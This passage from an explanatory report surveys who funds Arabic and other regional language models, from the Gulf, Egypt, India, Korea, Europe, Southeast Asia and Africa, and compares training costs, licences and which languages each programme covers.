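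The training approach changed again with Jais 3. *Jais 3* (2026) describes six models, of 0.9, 3.7, 7, 32, 36 and 375 billion parameters. Each continues the training of a model of the same size from K2 Horizon, a general series that MBZUAI (2026) had launched six weeks earlier. MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models developed both series and worked on Jais 3 with Inception42, according to Emarat Al Youm's *«جيس 3».. منظومة ذكاء اصطناعي للكلام والكتابة والوكلاء بـ «العربية»* (2026). The paper also lists Cerebras as a partner.

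The Jais team started from the finished K2 Horizon models, which could already follow instructions and use tools such as web search. Most developers start from a model that has only been pre-trained, because further training on new text can damage the skills that fine-tuning added. The team tried to prevent this by mixing some of K2 Horizon's later training material, including worked reasoning and examples of tool use, into every stage. They also kept the tokenizer, which already handled Arabic well because K2 Horizon's developers had trained it on text that was about a quarter Arabic.

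"Continued pre-training" makes Jais 3 sound cheap, like Fanar, and the Arabic part of the work may well have been. But the same university also paid for the starting models. The paper gives the size of each and the number of tokens it saw, which is enough for a rough estimate:

| K2 Horizon model | Parameters used per token | Tokens in pre-training | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 0.9 billion | 5 trillion | 3 × 10²² |
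| 3.7 billion | 3.8 billion | 21.9 trillion | 5 × 10²³ |
| 7 billion | 7 billion | 21.9 trillion | 9 × 10²³ |
| 32 billion | 32 billion | 21.9 trillion | 4.2 × 10²⁴ |
| 36 billion | 4.7 billion | 21.9 trillion | 6 × 10²³ |
| 375 billion | 24 billion | 15.1 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |

The 32-billion-parameter model took twice as much computing as the 375-billion one because the larger model, like the 36-billion one, uses only a small part of its parameters for any one token. The whole series took about 8.4 × 10²⁴ operations, nine times as many as the larger Jais 2. That much computing would cost about $18 million on H100s at $3 an hour. The true cost must be higher, because the estimate leaves out failed runs, later training stages and the computing needed to generate about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text.

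Text in languages other than English made up only about 7 per cent of K2 Horizon's pre-training material, with Arabic the second largest of 17 languages. Most of the money spent on K2 Horizon therefore went towards general ability, which Jais 3 then gained at no cost. Qatar similarly built on Google's model, but Abu Dhabi funded both the base model and the Arabic one, which few other governments could afford to do.

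The two series are also unusually open. *K2-Horizon* (2026) lists 380 saved stages of training, 21.6 terabytes of training data and 17 collections of code, all free to download, and the models are licensed under Apache 2.0. The Jais 3 team released the weights, saved stages, training logs and samples of the data. A group in Khartoum or Algiers could in principle continue training any of the six models from any saved stage.

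Abu Dhabi also funds a second line of Arabic models, unrelated to Jais. They belong to TII's Falcon series, which began in 2023 with general models. In May 2025 TII released Falcon Arabic, a 7-billion-parameter model made by training Falcon 3 further on Arabic text and adding 32,000 Arabic entries to its vocabulary. Hakim Hacid, the institute's chief researcher, describes the training text as native Arabic, both formal and dialectal, in The National's *Why every Arab country is racing to build its own large language*. Falcon-H1-Arabic followed in January 2026, in sizes of 3, 7 and 34 billion parameters. It combines the usual design, which compares each token with every earlier one, with layers that keep a running summary of fixed size, so long documents take less computation.

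TII lets people download both models under its own Falcon licence, which allows commercial use but sets conditions. Hacid told The National that nobody forced the institute to open the models, and that it did so because openness speeds up innovation and builds trust. That explanation is reasonable, but a newcomer competing with OpenAI and Google also has little chance of attracting developers without open models.

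The newest Emirati product, however, is based on an American model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Inception42 developed Siraj, an Arabic model for ministries and companies, with Microsoft and launched it in July 2026. Customers reach it through Compass, a platform from Core42, another G42 company, according to Al Bayan's *«إنسبشن 42» تطلق نموذج «سراج» باللغة العربية* (2026). The public cannot download GPT-4.1 or a model built on it. Within four months, the same company put its name to this closed product and to an open one on an Emirati base, probably because Jais serves research and reputation while Siraj has to satisfy paying customers, who care less about where a model comes from than about how well it works and what support they get when it fails. Microsoft also has a direct interest in G42, in which it invested $1.5 billion in 2024.

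### Saudi Arabia

SDAIA, the state agency behind the ranking that puts Saudi Arabia first in Arabic models, built the early versions of ALLaM, the country's main model, and described them in a 2024 paper. It adapted Llama 2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, adding Arabic entries to the vocabulary. It also trained a separate 7-billion-parameter model from scratch, first on about 4 trillion tokens of English and then on a mixture of Arabic and English. SDAIA trained the models on clusters of Nvidia A100 chips and later put a 7-billion-parameter version online under the Apache 2.0 licence.

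In May 2025 the work moved to a new company, Humain. The Public Investment Fund, the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, owns Humain, so the state still pays, but the company is supposed to earn money. Some staff moved too, including Yaser Al-Onaizan, who had run SDAIA's national centre for AI and became Humain's head of data and models.

Humain's first large model, ALLaM 34B, has 34 billion parameters and runs the company's free app, Humain Chat. Arab News' *How Saudi Arabia’s Humain is pushing Arabic AI to the global frontier* (2025) says the company built the model from scratch in Arabic, using more than 500 billion Arabic tokens. More than 600 subject experts and 250 evaluators checked and improved the training material. If those 850 people each worked for only one month at $3,000, their pay would total about $2.6 million, more than the estimated cost of renting chips for Jais 2.

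Press accounts of the programme often overstate its achievements. Arab News calls ALLaM 34B the largest Arabic-first model in the world, although the Jais family already included 70-billion-parameter models in 2024. Those models were adapted from Llama 2, so the claim may hold for models trained from scratch, at least until Jais 2 appeared two months later. The National describes Humain Chat as the Kingdom's first home-grown Arabic language model, which overlooks SDAIA's earlier work. Arab News also contrasts ALLaM with adapting foreign technology, but less than a year later Humain announced humain-m3, the Arabic model it had commissioned from MiniMax (TradeArabia, *HUMAIN unveils frontier Arabic language model developed by MiniMax*).

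Saudi announcements involve enormous sums, but very little of the money is for Arabic models. According to Arab News, Amazon's cloud business is investing $5 billion in an "AI Zone" in the Kingdom, and Nvidia is working with Humain on data centres with hundreds of thousands of chips. These are announced infrastructure plans, and most of the capacity would serve other customers and purposes. Five billion dollars is about 2,500 times the estimated cost of renting the chips to train Jais 2. With 200,000 H100s, Humain could in theory repeat that training run in a little over three hours. If the plans go ahead, a shortage of chips will no longer limit Saudi work on Arabic, though a shortage of text or specialists still might.

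The same caution applies to Humain's latest plans. Alhamawi (2026), in *HUMAIN CEO unveils December AI stack rollout, HUMAIN+ launch plans for 2027*, reports that the world's largest open-weight model, with 3 trillion parameters, will be available in Saudi Arabia in December 2026. "Available" could mean that Humain has trained the model itself, which would make it a Saudi model, or that Humain will run another developer's model in its data centres.

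Market forecasts are an even worse guide to funding. The National begins its article by stating that investment in Arabic AI is soaring and that the market will exceed $160 billion by 2030. The forecast comes from the market research firm Grand View Research and covers all AI in the Middle East and North Africa, from bank software to cameras, so it doesn't show how much anyone will spend on language models, let alone Arabic ones.

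### Qatar

Qatar's programme is smaller. The Qatar Computing Research Institute, part of Hamad Bin Khalifa University, builds Fanar with government partners and sponsorship from the communications ministry. For the first version, the team trained a model with 7 billion parameters from scratch and made another with 9 billion by continuing the training of Google's Gemma 2. They released the larger model under the Apache 2.0 licence.

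Darwish says the cost of chips led the team to keep to these sizes and focus on better data and more efficient training. Training one model from scratch while adapting an existing one also let the team compare the two approaches directly. For Fanar 2.0, in 2026, it stopped training from scratch and adapted the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. This took half the chip time that Darwish gives for training a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch, and produced a model almost four times as large.

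In return for this saving, Qatar depends on Google for its base model and must accept Google's terms. The terms for Gemma 3, including the list of forbidden uses, also apply to any model derived from it. The government probably sees this as a minor inconvenience, since the banned uses are mostly things like fraud and malware. Qatar is among the world's richest countries per inhabitant, yet its team gave up training from scratch, which makes the Emirati approach look like the exception even within the Gulf.

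### Egypt

Egypt has more people than any other Arab country and many researchers who work on Arabic. The communications ministry's Applied Innovation Center built Egypt's national model, Karnak, starting from existing open models and adding documents published in Egypt and other Arab countries. Telecompaper's *Egyptian government launches pilot version of Karnak Chat* describes a trial version of a chatbot that runs on the model.

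Egypt's government has modest computing power. *اليوم السابع يواصل نشر الاستراتيجية الوطنية للذكاء الاصطناعي* (السيد, 2026), a Youm7 newspaper article on the national AI strategy, mentions a high-performance computer with 68 graphics processors. It also mentions an application that, according to the government, recognises the Egyptian dialect with 94.1 per cent accuracy.

If all 68 were H100s, and many data centres have older chips, the machine could manage these jobs in the following times:

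| Training job | Chip-hours | Time on 68 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Adapting Gemma 3, as Qatar did for Fanar 2.0 | 75,000 | about 46 days |
| Training the larger Jais 2 from scratch | 640,000 | about 13 months |
| Pre-training all six K2 Horizon models | 5.8 million | about 10 years |

The first job is realistic. The second is barely realistic, because it would take up the whole machine and the result would be out of date before it was ready. Egypt therefore appears to have had no real choice but to build on open models. Qatar, with about 3 million people, has nearly four times as many chips for Fanar alone, or more than a hundred times as many per person.

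Private money in Egypt goes more to companies that use models than to companies that train large ones. The start-up Intella raised $12.5 million in a round led by Prosus Ventures, The National reports. It spent 18 months collecting and labelling dialect speech and text, and it sells speech recognition and a conversational agent to banks, telephone companies and governments. Its chief executive, Nour Taher, says the company builds small models for particular industries or fine-tunes existing ones. Intella could have paid several times over for the chips to train a model like Jais 2. It evidently saw a better return in data that larger competitors lack, and free models from Abu Dhabi can only have made that choice easier.

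### Arab countries without large programmes

In the other Arab countries, the models mostly resemble AraBERT in size and purpose. Algerian researchers released DziriBERT in 2021, after training it on about a million tweets in Algerian Arabic, written in both Arabic and Latin letters. In Tunisia, the start-up iCompass worked with InstaDeep, an AI company founded in Tunis, on TunBERT, a similar model for the Tunisian dialect. A Moroccan company, AIOX Labs, and a laboratory at a Rabat institute made DarijaBERT for Moroccan Arabic. In Jordan, the company behind the website Mawdoo3 further trained an existing Arabic model on 10 million tweets from across the region to tell dialects apart. Sudanese Arabic has a model called SudaBERT. Iraq, which has more than 40 million people, seems to have no well-known model of its own.

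These models show that the countries have people who can train a model and find text in the local dialect. But none of them is a large language model or can power a chatbot, and the researchers had no way to train larger ones.

Fadi Ghandour, who chairs the investment company Wamda, told The National that Jordan and Lebanon have exceptional engineers, that many already contribute to Arabic models, and that Gulf companies are recruiting many of them or employing them in Amman and Irbid. Ghandour invests in start-ups in the region, so he has reason to praise its talent, and he gave no numbers. But his account fits what else is known about the field. A Jordanian engineer's work on an Emirati model counts as Emirati in rankings by country, even though Jordan bore the cost of educating the engineer.

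The Gulf also builds models for other countries' dialects. The best-known large models for Moroccan and Egyptian Arabic, Atlas-Chat and Nile-Chat, both come from MBZUAI, whose Paris laboratory led the work. The researchers made Atlas-Chat by fine-tuning Google's Gemma 2, in sizes from 2 to 27 billion parameters, on instructions and conversations in Moroccan Arabic. Nile-Chat covers Egyptian Arabic written in Arabic or Latin letters. Several of their developers, including Guokan Shang, first author on both papers, also worked on Jais 2.

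Labess is a chat model for Tunisian Arabic from Linagora, a French software company. Linagora built it by further training a 7-billion-parameter model from the Jais family, which the Emirati company Inception had adapted from Llama 2, a model from the American company Meta. Each company paid for its own stage, and Tunisians can use the result for free. Nobody in Tunisia had to fund the model, but nobody there decided what it should be good at.

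Arrangements like these are the strongest argument that a country can do without its own programme, but they depend on someone abroad taking an interest. Moroccan, Egyptian, Sudanese and Iraqi Arabic all have tens of millions of speakers. MBZUAI's laboratory has researchers who know the first two, but Sudanese and Iraqi Arabic have so far mostly been limited to a share of the dialect text in general Arabic models.

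### Models from abroad

For a time, groups outside the Arab world were ahead of those inside it. At the University of British Columbia in Canada, El Moatez Billah Nagoudi, Muhammad Abdul-Mageed and colleagues built JASMINE, a series of text-generating models described in a 2023 paper. The models have from 300 million to 6.7 billion parameters, and all were trained from scratch on about 235 gigabytes of Arabic text, ten times as much as AraBERT had. Canadian research grants and public computing centres supported the work. The group did not release the models publicly, partly out of concern about misuse, but planned to share them with interested researchers.

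JASMINE was the largest model a university group could reasonably attempt. Within months Jais overtook it, with twice as many parameters and a licence that allowed any use. Work abroad and work in the Gulf were never fully separate, since Abdul-Mageed also held a post at MBZUAI at the time.

Companies and consortia outside the Arab world have also made Arabic models. An international project trained BLOOM on a French public supercomputer in 2022 and included Arabic among its 46 languages. The Canadian company Cohere released Command R7B Arabic in February 2025 for businesses that want a model to answer from their own documents. Researchers can use the weights for free, but commercial users must pay. A group based mainly in China adapted Llama 2 to make AceGPT.

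Cohere's model is the clearest sign that Arabic can attract private investment, because the company expects to earn money from customers in the Gulf. Those customers are largely ministries and state companies, though, so some of the money still comes from Gulf governments through their purchases.

The table gives model sizes in billions of parameters. It omits budgets because hardly any of these organisations publish what they spent on a model.

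| Programme | Funder | Size | Route | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AraBERT, 2020 | American University of Beirut, with free chips from Google | 0.14 | From scratch | Free to download |
| JASMINE, 2023 | Canadian research grants | 0.3–6.7 | From scratch | For researchers |
| Jais, 2023 | G42 and MBZUAI, Abu Dhabi | 13 | From scratch | Apache 2.0 |
| Jais 2, 2025 | G42 and MBZUAI, Abu Dhabi | 8 and 70 | From scratch | Apache 2.0 for the 8-billion model; commercial use allowed for both |
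| Jais 3, 2026 | G42 and MBZUAI, Abu Dhabi | 0.9–375 | Continued from MBZUAI's K2 Horizon | Open weights; K2 Horizon is under Apache 2.0 |
| Falcon Arabic, 2025, and Falcon-H1-Arabic, 2026 | Abu Dhabi government, through TII | 3–34 | Continued from TII's own Falcon models | Falcon licence, with conditions on use |
| Siraj, 2026 | Inception42, with Microsoft | Undisclosed | Based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | Closed; sold as a service |
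| ALLaM, 2024 | Saudi government, through SDAIA | 7–70 | Llama 2 adapted; one 7-billion model from scratch | Apache 2.0 for a 7-billion version |
| ALLaM 34B, 2025 | Public Investment Fund, through Humain | 34 | From scratch, according to Humain | Offered through Humain's services |
| Fanar, first version | Qatari government | 7 and 9 | From scratch (7); continued from Gemma 2 (9) | Apache 2.0 for the 9-billion model |
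| Fanar 2.0, 2026 | Qatari government | 27 | Continued from Gemma 3 | Google's Gemma terms apply |
| Karnak | Egyptian communications ministry | Not given | Adapted from open models | Not given; chatbot in trial |
| Atlas-Chat, for Moroccan Arabic | MBZUAI, Abu Dhabi | 2–27 | Fine-tuned from Gemma 2 | Google's Gemma terms apply |
| Command R7B Arabic, 2025 | Cohere, Canada | 7 | Adapted from Cohere's own model | Free for non-commercial use |

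## Funding for other languages: national, corporate and community programmes

Outside the Arab world, governments pay for some regional models, technology companies for others, and charities for a few very small ones. The funder mostly determines which languages are chosen. A government, for instance, tends to start from its list of recognised languages, which can omit a language with 50 million speakers and include one with 25,000.

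### India

India's government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) puts the budget at ₹10,372 crore, or about $1.15 billion at ₹90 to the dollar. Only part of it is for language models, since the mission also pays for data laboratories, training and AI centres in the states. Bhashini, which began in 2022, pays universities to collect text and speech and to build translation and speech recognition systems for Indian languages. Most of these systems are small models for a single task, but developers of larger models can train on much of the data.

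The government selects developers to build the models and gives them cheap access to chips in private data centres. More than 38,000 chips are available at ₹65 (about $0.72) an hour, according to PIB, the government's press office. That is roughly a quarter of the $3 a commercial customer might pay for an H100. The mission first chose 12 organisations from more than 500 proposals. ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the government had identified 20 proposals to support, 12 for large language models and eight for small ones. It had also approved 9.3 million chip-hours for 237 projects of all kinds. The average project therefore gets about 39,000 hours, half of what Qatar's team used to adapt Gemma 3, though the big model developers presumably get far more.

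The best known of them is Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru. PIB values the state's financial and computing support for Sarvam at ₹246.72 crore, or about $27 million. In return, the government is set to take 1 to 2 per cent of the company through instruments that convert into shares, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. The funding round linked to the deal valued Sarvam at $1.5 billion, so the stake would be worth $15–30 million, which at the upper end is about as much as the state's support.

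Private investors have since put in much more. Sarvam raised $345 million in 2026, out of $399 million for all start-ups building AI for Indian languages (Das, 2026, *Sarvam Secures 87% of Indic AI Funding in 2026, Tracxn Reports*). The government had picked Sarvam the year before, and its backing may well have helped to attract the investors. BharatGen, a group of universities led by IIT Bombay, depends much more on public money. The mission promised it nearly ₹1,000 crore in 2025, about four times Sarvam's aid.

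Sarvam has released two models, with about 30 and 105 billion parameters, and BharatGen has released one, Param2, with 17 billion. IMPRI's *From Proposals to Products* lists 22 Indian languages for both Param2 and the smaller Sarvam model. The number comes from the Eighth Schedule of the Indian constitution, which names 22 languages that the state has a duty to develop. The schedule includes Sanskrit, which has fewer than 25,000 native speakers, but not Bhojpuri, which 50.6 million people gave as their mother tongue in the 2011 census. The census counts Bhojpuri as a form of Hindi.

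The government has said for years that it has no fixed criteria for adding languages to the schedule, so there is little reasoning to examine. Most Bhojpuri speakers who went to school can read Hindi, so they can use a model in Hindi. Their position is somewhat like that of Moroccans who have to write to a chatbot in Modern Standard Arabic.

The electronics ministry launched the mission's newest models, called Chariot-1, on 26 November 2026. IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) describes a language model and a speech model, both trained from scratch in India. Most Indian scripts descend from a common ancestor, so their letters correspond even where they look nothing alike. For the language model, the developers used this correspondence to map 1,012 characters from 12 scripts onto a shared alphabet of 350 letters. Related words in Hindi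 and Gujarati can then become similar strings, and the model can apply what it learns in one language to another. The developers report up to 2.5 times fewer tokens than with OpenAI's tokenizer, and results 5 to 8 per cent better in Indian languages for the same amount of computing. This fits the finding in *ATLAS* that training on one language improves results in another more when the two share a script.

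The Chariot speech model speaks English and ten Indian languages, but not Urdu. About 51 million Indians speak Urdu, more than speak Kannada, Odia, Malayalam or Punjabi, all of which Chariot supports. IANS gives no reason for Urdu's omission. The ten languages all use scripts from the same family, while Urdu uses a form of the Arabic script, so a shared Indian alphabet would probably help little with Urdu. Most Urdu speakers would easily understand a Hindi voice, but it couldn't read Urdu text aloud.

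In November 2026 Sarvam also faced public criticism over a new service that runs open-weight models, including Chinese ones, for paying customers. Critics asked why a company with subsidised chips was building a business on foreign models. According to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala, the government replied that its aid pays for Indian models and that the commercial service is separate. Sarvam said the service runs on chips it bought with private money. In *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan consider the criticism legitimate but blame policy more, because the government backed a few champions without building an industry around them. Nobody has shown that Sarvam misused the aid, but the company evidently sees demand in India for models other than its own.

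### South Korea

South Korea spends far more per language because it has only one to serve. Korean has about 80 million speakers and global models handle it well, so the aim was not to support a neglected language. *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026) reports that the science ministry launched a contest in June 2025 for a Korean model at least 95 per cent as good as the world's best. The ministry chose five teams that August and planned to keep eliminating the weakest until two were left.

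The Korea Times (2025) put the contest's budget at about 200 billion won ($136 million) for chips, data and staff, while *South Korea funds LG Exaone 4.0, SKT A.X for AI sovereignty* (Gülen, 2025) put it at 530 billion won ($390 million). The larger figure is more believable for the contest as a whole, because the chips for 2026 alone come to more than 200 billion won. A ministry official said that renting chips for the three teams still competing in the second half of 2026 would cost 120 billion won, according to *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억* (안, 2026). That is 40 billion won, or about $30 million, for each team's 1,000 or so Nvidia B200s, which are newer and faster than the H100. In the first half of the year, four teams had about 768 chips each, which at the same price would have cost about another 120 billion won.

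Each Korean team thus gets more in six months than India has given Sarvam in total, and Sarvam's models have to cover 22 languages.

The scoring suggests that the ministry is paying for more than benchmark performance. In August 2026 it eliminated the start-up Motif Technologies, whose model had the best benchmark results of the four. Motif 3 scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general test of ability, while Upstage's model scored 37, SK Telecom's 35 and LG AI Research's 31, according to *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026). The ministry itself ranked Motif 3 tenth in the world and first outside the United States and China.

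However, benchmarks counted for only 40 of the 100 points. Experts awarded 35 and users 25, and the ministry considered Motif's model less usable and less widely applicable than the others. Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, reports that the ministry praised SK Telecom for mathematics, Korean and large commercial deployments, and Upstage for its work with a Korean web portal and a Korean chip maker. Skill in Korean was one of many considerations in what is mainly an industrial policy. Only 2.4 points separated the best and worst teams in the experts' scores, and 5 in the users' scores. Motif objected and asked to see the detailed marks.

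The government has since started to doubt its plan. From March 2027 it intends to invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) in a separate project to compete with the leading Chinese open models. Of this, 3.9 trillion won is for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won is for training data (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). The chip budget works out at about $290,000 per chip, so it presumably includes servers, buildings or running costs. Participating companies must match the state's money, and the state will own shares.

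The original contest continues, and the ministry now expects to name the two finalists in February 2027. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University questions whether the contest still has a purpose, since companies and public bodies will prefer the better Korean model once one exists (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, has argued that industry often needs something cheaper and more specialised than the largest models. That is true, but it is a much more modest goal than reaching 95 per cent of the performance of the world's best models.

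### Switzerland

Two Swiss technical universities (EPFL and ETH Zurich) and the national supercomputing centre (CSCS) built Apertus, a single public model for more than a thousand languages (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, *Apertus*, 2025). They released it in September 2025 in two sizes, 8 and 70 billion parameters, under the Apache 2.0 licence and with the training code.

The team trained Apertus from scratch on about 15 trillion tokens, around 40 per cent of them in languages other than English. By the usual rule of thumb, training the larger model took 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about seven times as many as the larger Jais 2. Renting H100s for this training would cost about $13 million at $3 an hour, but the team used Switzerland's national supercomputer, Alps, so most of the Swiss contribution was computing time on a machine taxpayers had already bought.

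The average of $13,000 per language ($13 million divided by a thousand) means very little. The developers took most of the text from the web, where nearly all text is in a few dozen languages, so most of the thousand languages had a minute share of the training. Romansh, which has perhaps 60,000 speakers, is an exception. It is a national language of Switzerland, and the team prepared special training material for it.

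### Europe and Latin America

The European Union funds models that cover more languages than any single member would need. EuroLLM began in 2024 as a project of the Portuguese company Unbabel and several universities, with computing time on MareNostrum 5, a European supercomputer in Barcelona. The 9-billion-parameter model was trained on about 4 trillion tokens in the Union's 24 official languages and 11 others, including Arabic, Hindi, Turkish and Catalan. Renting chips to train it would cost about $450,000 by the rule of thumb. Anyone can download the model under the Apache 2.0 licence.

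OpenEuroLLM is a larger project that started in February 2025 and runs for three years. It has a budget of €37.4 million, of which the European Union provides €20.6 million. Charles University in Prague coordinates 20 universities, companies and computing centres. They plan to build open models for all 24 official EU languages and several languages of countries that want to join the EU.

Official status greatly helps small languages. Maltese, with about half a million speakers, is guaranteed a place among EuroLLM's 35 languages. Romani has several million speakers across Europe but isn't included, because no member state has made it an official national language. Romani speakers also write in many dialects without a common spelling, which makes text harder to collect, but this didn't affect the list, which was settled by law.

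Latin America's shared project, Latam-GPT, has a much smaller budget. Chile's national AI centre, CENIA, leads it with dozens of institutions in other countries, and presented the model in February 2026. The team adapted a Llama model with 70 billion parameters for about $550,000, most of it from CENIA and the development bank CAF. Latam-GPT works mainly in Spanish and Portuguese, which global models already handle well, so it adds regional knowledge, for example of Latin American history and law. The developers want to add Indigenous languages later, such as Quechua, which has around 8 million speakers, but they have much less text for them.

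### Southeast Asia: Singapore and Alibaba

In their survey of Arabic models, Al-Khalifa and colleagues recommend a pan-Arab consortium and give two examples of what Arab countries could achieve together. One is EuroLLM, which is a reasonable example. The other is SeaLLM, a series of models for Southeast Asian languages, which they say Southeast Asian nations developed jointly by sharing datasets and co-funding the research.

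This seems to be wrong. The only work on SeaLLM that they cite is *SeaLLMs* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), whose 17 authors all give their affiliation as DAMO Academy, the research institute of the Chinese company Alibaba. *SeaLLMs* names no government as a funder or partner, and its acknowledgements list three linguists. DAMO hired the native speakers who checked the training examples. Alibaba has commercial reasons to pay for such a model, since it owns the online shop Lazada and sells cloud services across the region. The example is therefore evidence that a large company may serve several countries' languages without their governments contributing, and it doesn't support the case for a consortium.

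SEA-LION is the closest thing Southeast Asia has to a regional public programme, but it depends mainly on Singapore, which announced S$70 million (about $52 million) in December 2023 for a national programme that includes it. *SEA-LION* (2025) lists 11 languages: English, Chinese, Indonesian, Vietnamese, Malay, Thai, Burmese, Lao, Filipino, Tamil and Khmer. These are the official languages of Singapore and its neighbours, apart from those of East Timor. Tamil is included because it is one of Singapore's four official languages.

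Singapore's team trained its first models from scratch, then switched to adapting other developers' models, as Qatar did later. When Alibaba's researchers tested the early 7-billion-parameter model on school exam questions, it got about 24 per cent right in both English and Indonesian, roughly what guessing would achieve with four options. Meta's Llama 2, with 13 billion parameters, got 61 per cent in English and 36 per cent in Indonesian. Alibaba was a competitor and may not be impartial, but the gap is so large that adapting an existing model must have looked like the sensible choice.

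*OpenSeal* (Nguyen, Qorib and Ng, 2026) describes the later versions. For version 3.5, the Singapore team further trained a Llama model and a Gemma model on 200 billion tokens: 110 billion in ten regional languages, 50 billion in English and 40 billion of code. Training the Gemma version took ten days on 64 H200 chips, or about 15,000 chip-hours, which would cost $46,000 at $3 per chip-hour. For version 4, the team further trained a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model on about 500 billion tokens in 11 languages, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 100 billion tokens in seven languages, which do not include Khmer or Lao.

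Neither list includes Javanese, which has more than 70 million native speakers, more than Khmer, Lao and Burmese combined, although the download pages of some version 3 models do mention Javanese and Sundanese. Javanese speakers learn Indonesian, Indonesia's official language, at school.

Alibaba left Javanese out at first too. Its researchers used a program to identify the language of each web page, kept the pages in English and nine regional languages, and discarded the rest. In their paper, they call the nine the "most common and representative" languages and acknowledge that the region has hundreds of others, such as Javanese and Tamil. The nine are not the most common by number of speakers, since they include Lao, which has only a few million, far fewer than Javanese. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers describe the nine as the region's official languages, which is more accurate.

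SeaLLM 3 closed both gaps by adding Javanese and Tamil. Sailor 2, from the research laboratory of the Singaporean internet company Sea and its partners, covers 13 regional languages, including Javanese, Sundanese, and three from the Philippines besides Tagalog. The first 450 billion tokens of training included only eight of the 13, and the last 50 billion added the others. The corporate models therefore now cover more of the region's large unofficial languages than Singapore's public model does. Companies that sell to people in Java have a commercial reason to support the languages their customers speak at home, even if those languages are not official.

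Companies' cost-saving measures also affect which languages are practical to support. When Alibaba's researchers developed SeaLLM, ChatGPT's tokenizer needed about 17 times as many tokens for a Burmese text as for the same text in English, so having GPT-4 judge SeaLLM's Burmese answers would have been expensive. The researchers enlarged SeaLLM's vocabulary, which reduced the ratio for Burmese to about two, and had SeaLLM judge its own answers instead. They had it compare each pair of answers in both orders and discarded the pairs for which its choice changed.

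Alibaba's largest contribution to Southeast Asian language models may be Qwen, a general model it didn't build for the region. SeaLLM 3, Sailor 2 and one version of SEA-LION 4 all start from Qwen. SEA-LION, Singapore's public programme, therefore relies on a Chinese company for the expensive first stage of training one version, and on Google for the other.

### Africa

African governments have so far put little money into language models. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, count about 13 African countries with an AI strategy or draft policy by July 2025, and describe the African Union's strategy as non-binding guidance. They also point out that only 37 per cent of Africans use the internet, compared with 67 per cent of people worldwide, so there is less text online to collect. Nigeria is a partial exception. In 2025 its government released N-ATLaS,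 an 8-billion-parameter Llama model adapted for Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba and Nigerian English.

Much of the earlier work came from Masakhane, a network of researchers and volunteers from across Africa that began in 2019. Members translate sentences, label texts and publish the results, often in their own time. Unlike with government lists, anyone willing to do the work can add a language, but the language needs educated speakers with computers and free time. Google's charitable arm gave the network's foundation $3 million in 2025 for work on more than 40 languages, or about $75,000 for each.

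Donors have concentrated on speech, which makes sense for languages that people speak every day but seldom write. The African Next Voices project used $2.2 million from the Gates Foundation to record 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages of Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, at a cost of about $244 per hour, or $122,000 per language. South Korea's planned budget for training data is about 270 times as large.

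InkubaLM is a small language model that the South African start-up Lelapa AI trained from scratch and released in 2024 for non-commercial use. It has about 0.4 billion parameters and works in Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba, isiZulu and isiXhosa, as well as English and French. One pass through its training text, about 2.4 billion tokens, would take a single H100 about four hours and cost less than $15 in rent. Even with dozens of passes and failed attempts, chips can't have been the main expense. Lelapa also had to find people to collect the text, clean it and judge the answers, and pay them from limited private investment.

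Amharic has more than 50 million speakers, including second-language speakers, but neither project covers it. African Next Voices left it out because its partners worked in three countries, and Amharic is spoken mainly in Ethiopia, which was not one of them. Funding local partners is a good way to get accurate recordings, but a donor will usually get the languages those partners speak, so the selection is rather haphazard.

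### What a language costs

As with Arabic, the cheapest way to add a language is to build on an existing model, and OpenSeal is the best example. Nguyen, Qorib and Ng at the National University of Singapore started from OLMo 2, an open model that an American non-profit institute had trained on 4 trillion tokens, almost all English. They added ten languages using parallel text (sentences paired with their translations). Training took 180 hours on eight H200 GPUs, which they estimate cost less than $12,000 at a commercial cloud rate. At $3 per GPU-hour, it would cost about $4,300.

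They chose this method after an experiment with a smaller model of 1 billion parameters. They trained five copies on 10 billion tokens each, changing only the mixture and order of the text. A quarter of the text was always English from OLMo's original training, to protect the model's existing skills. The copy for which the rest was all parallel text scored 24.1 for translation out of English, on a scale that measures overlap with human translations. The copy trained on ordinary text in each language scored 12.5. On a reasoning test of whether one sentence follows from another, the two were almost level, at 44.1 and 43.3 per cent.

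The low price also excludes the largest costs. Training OLMo 2 to that point would cost about $350,000 in chip rental, and most of the 404 million sentence pairs came from a collection that Meta's translation researchers had assembled. Indonesian had 70.5 million pairs and Lao 4.2 million. OpenSeal's ten languages are the same as SEA-LION's apart from English, and its developers used SEA-LION's text collection for comparison. Singapore's choice of languages thus carried over into OpenSeal, although its developers were free to choose others.

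The table compares the available funding figures. Chip rental is priced at $3 an hour, except for South Korea, where the ministry gave its own figure.

| Programme | What the sum covers | Sum | Languages | Per language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSeal | Chips for added training | $4,300 | 10 | $430 |
| SEA-LION 3.5, Gemma version | Chips for added training | $46,000 | 10 | $4,600 |
| EuroLLM, 9 billion | Chips for training from scratch | $450,000 | 35 | $13,000 |
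| African Next Voices | Speech recordings | $2.2 million | 18 | $122,000 |
| Latam-GPT | Project budget | $550,000 | 2 | $275,000 |
| Sarvam | Indian state aid | $27 million | 22 | $1.2 million |
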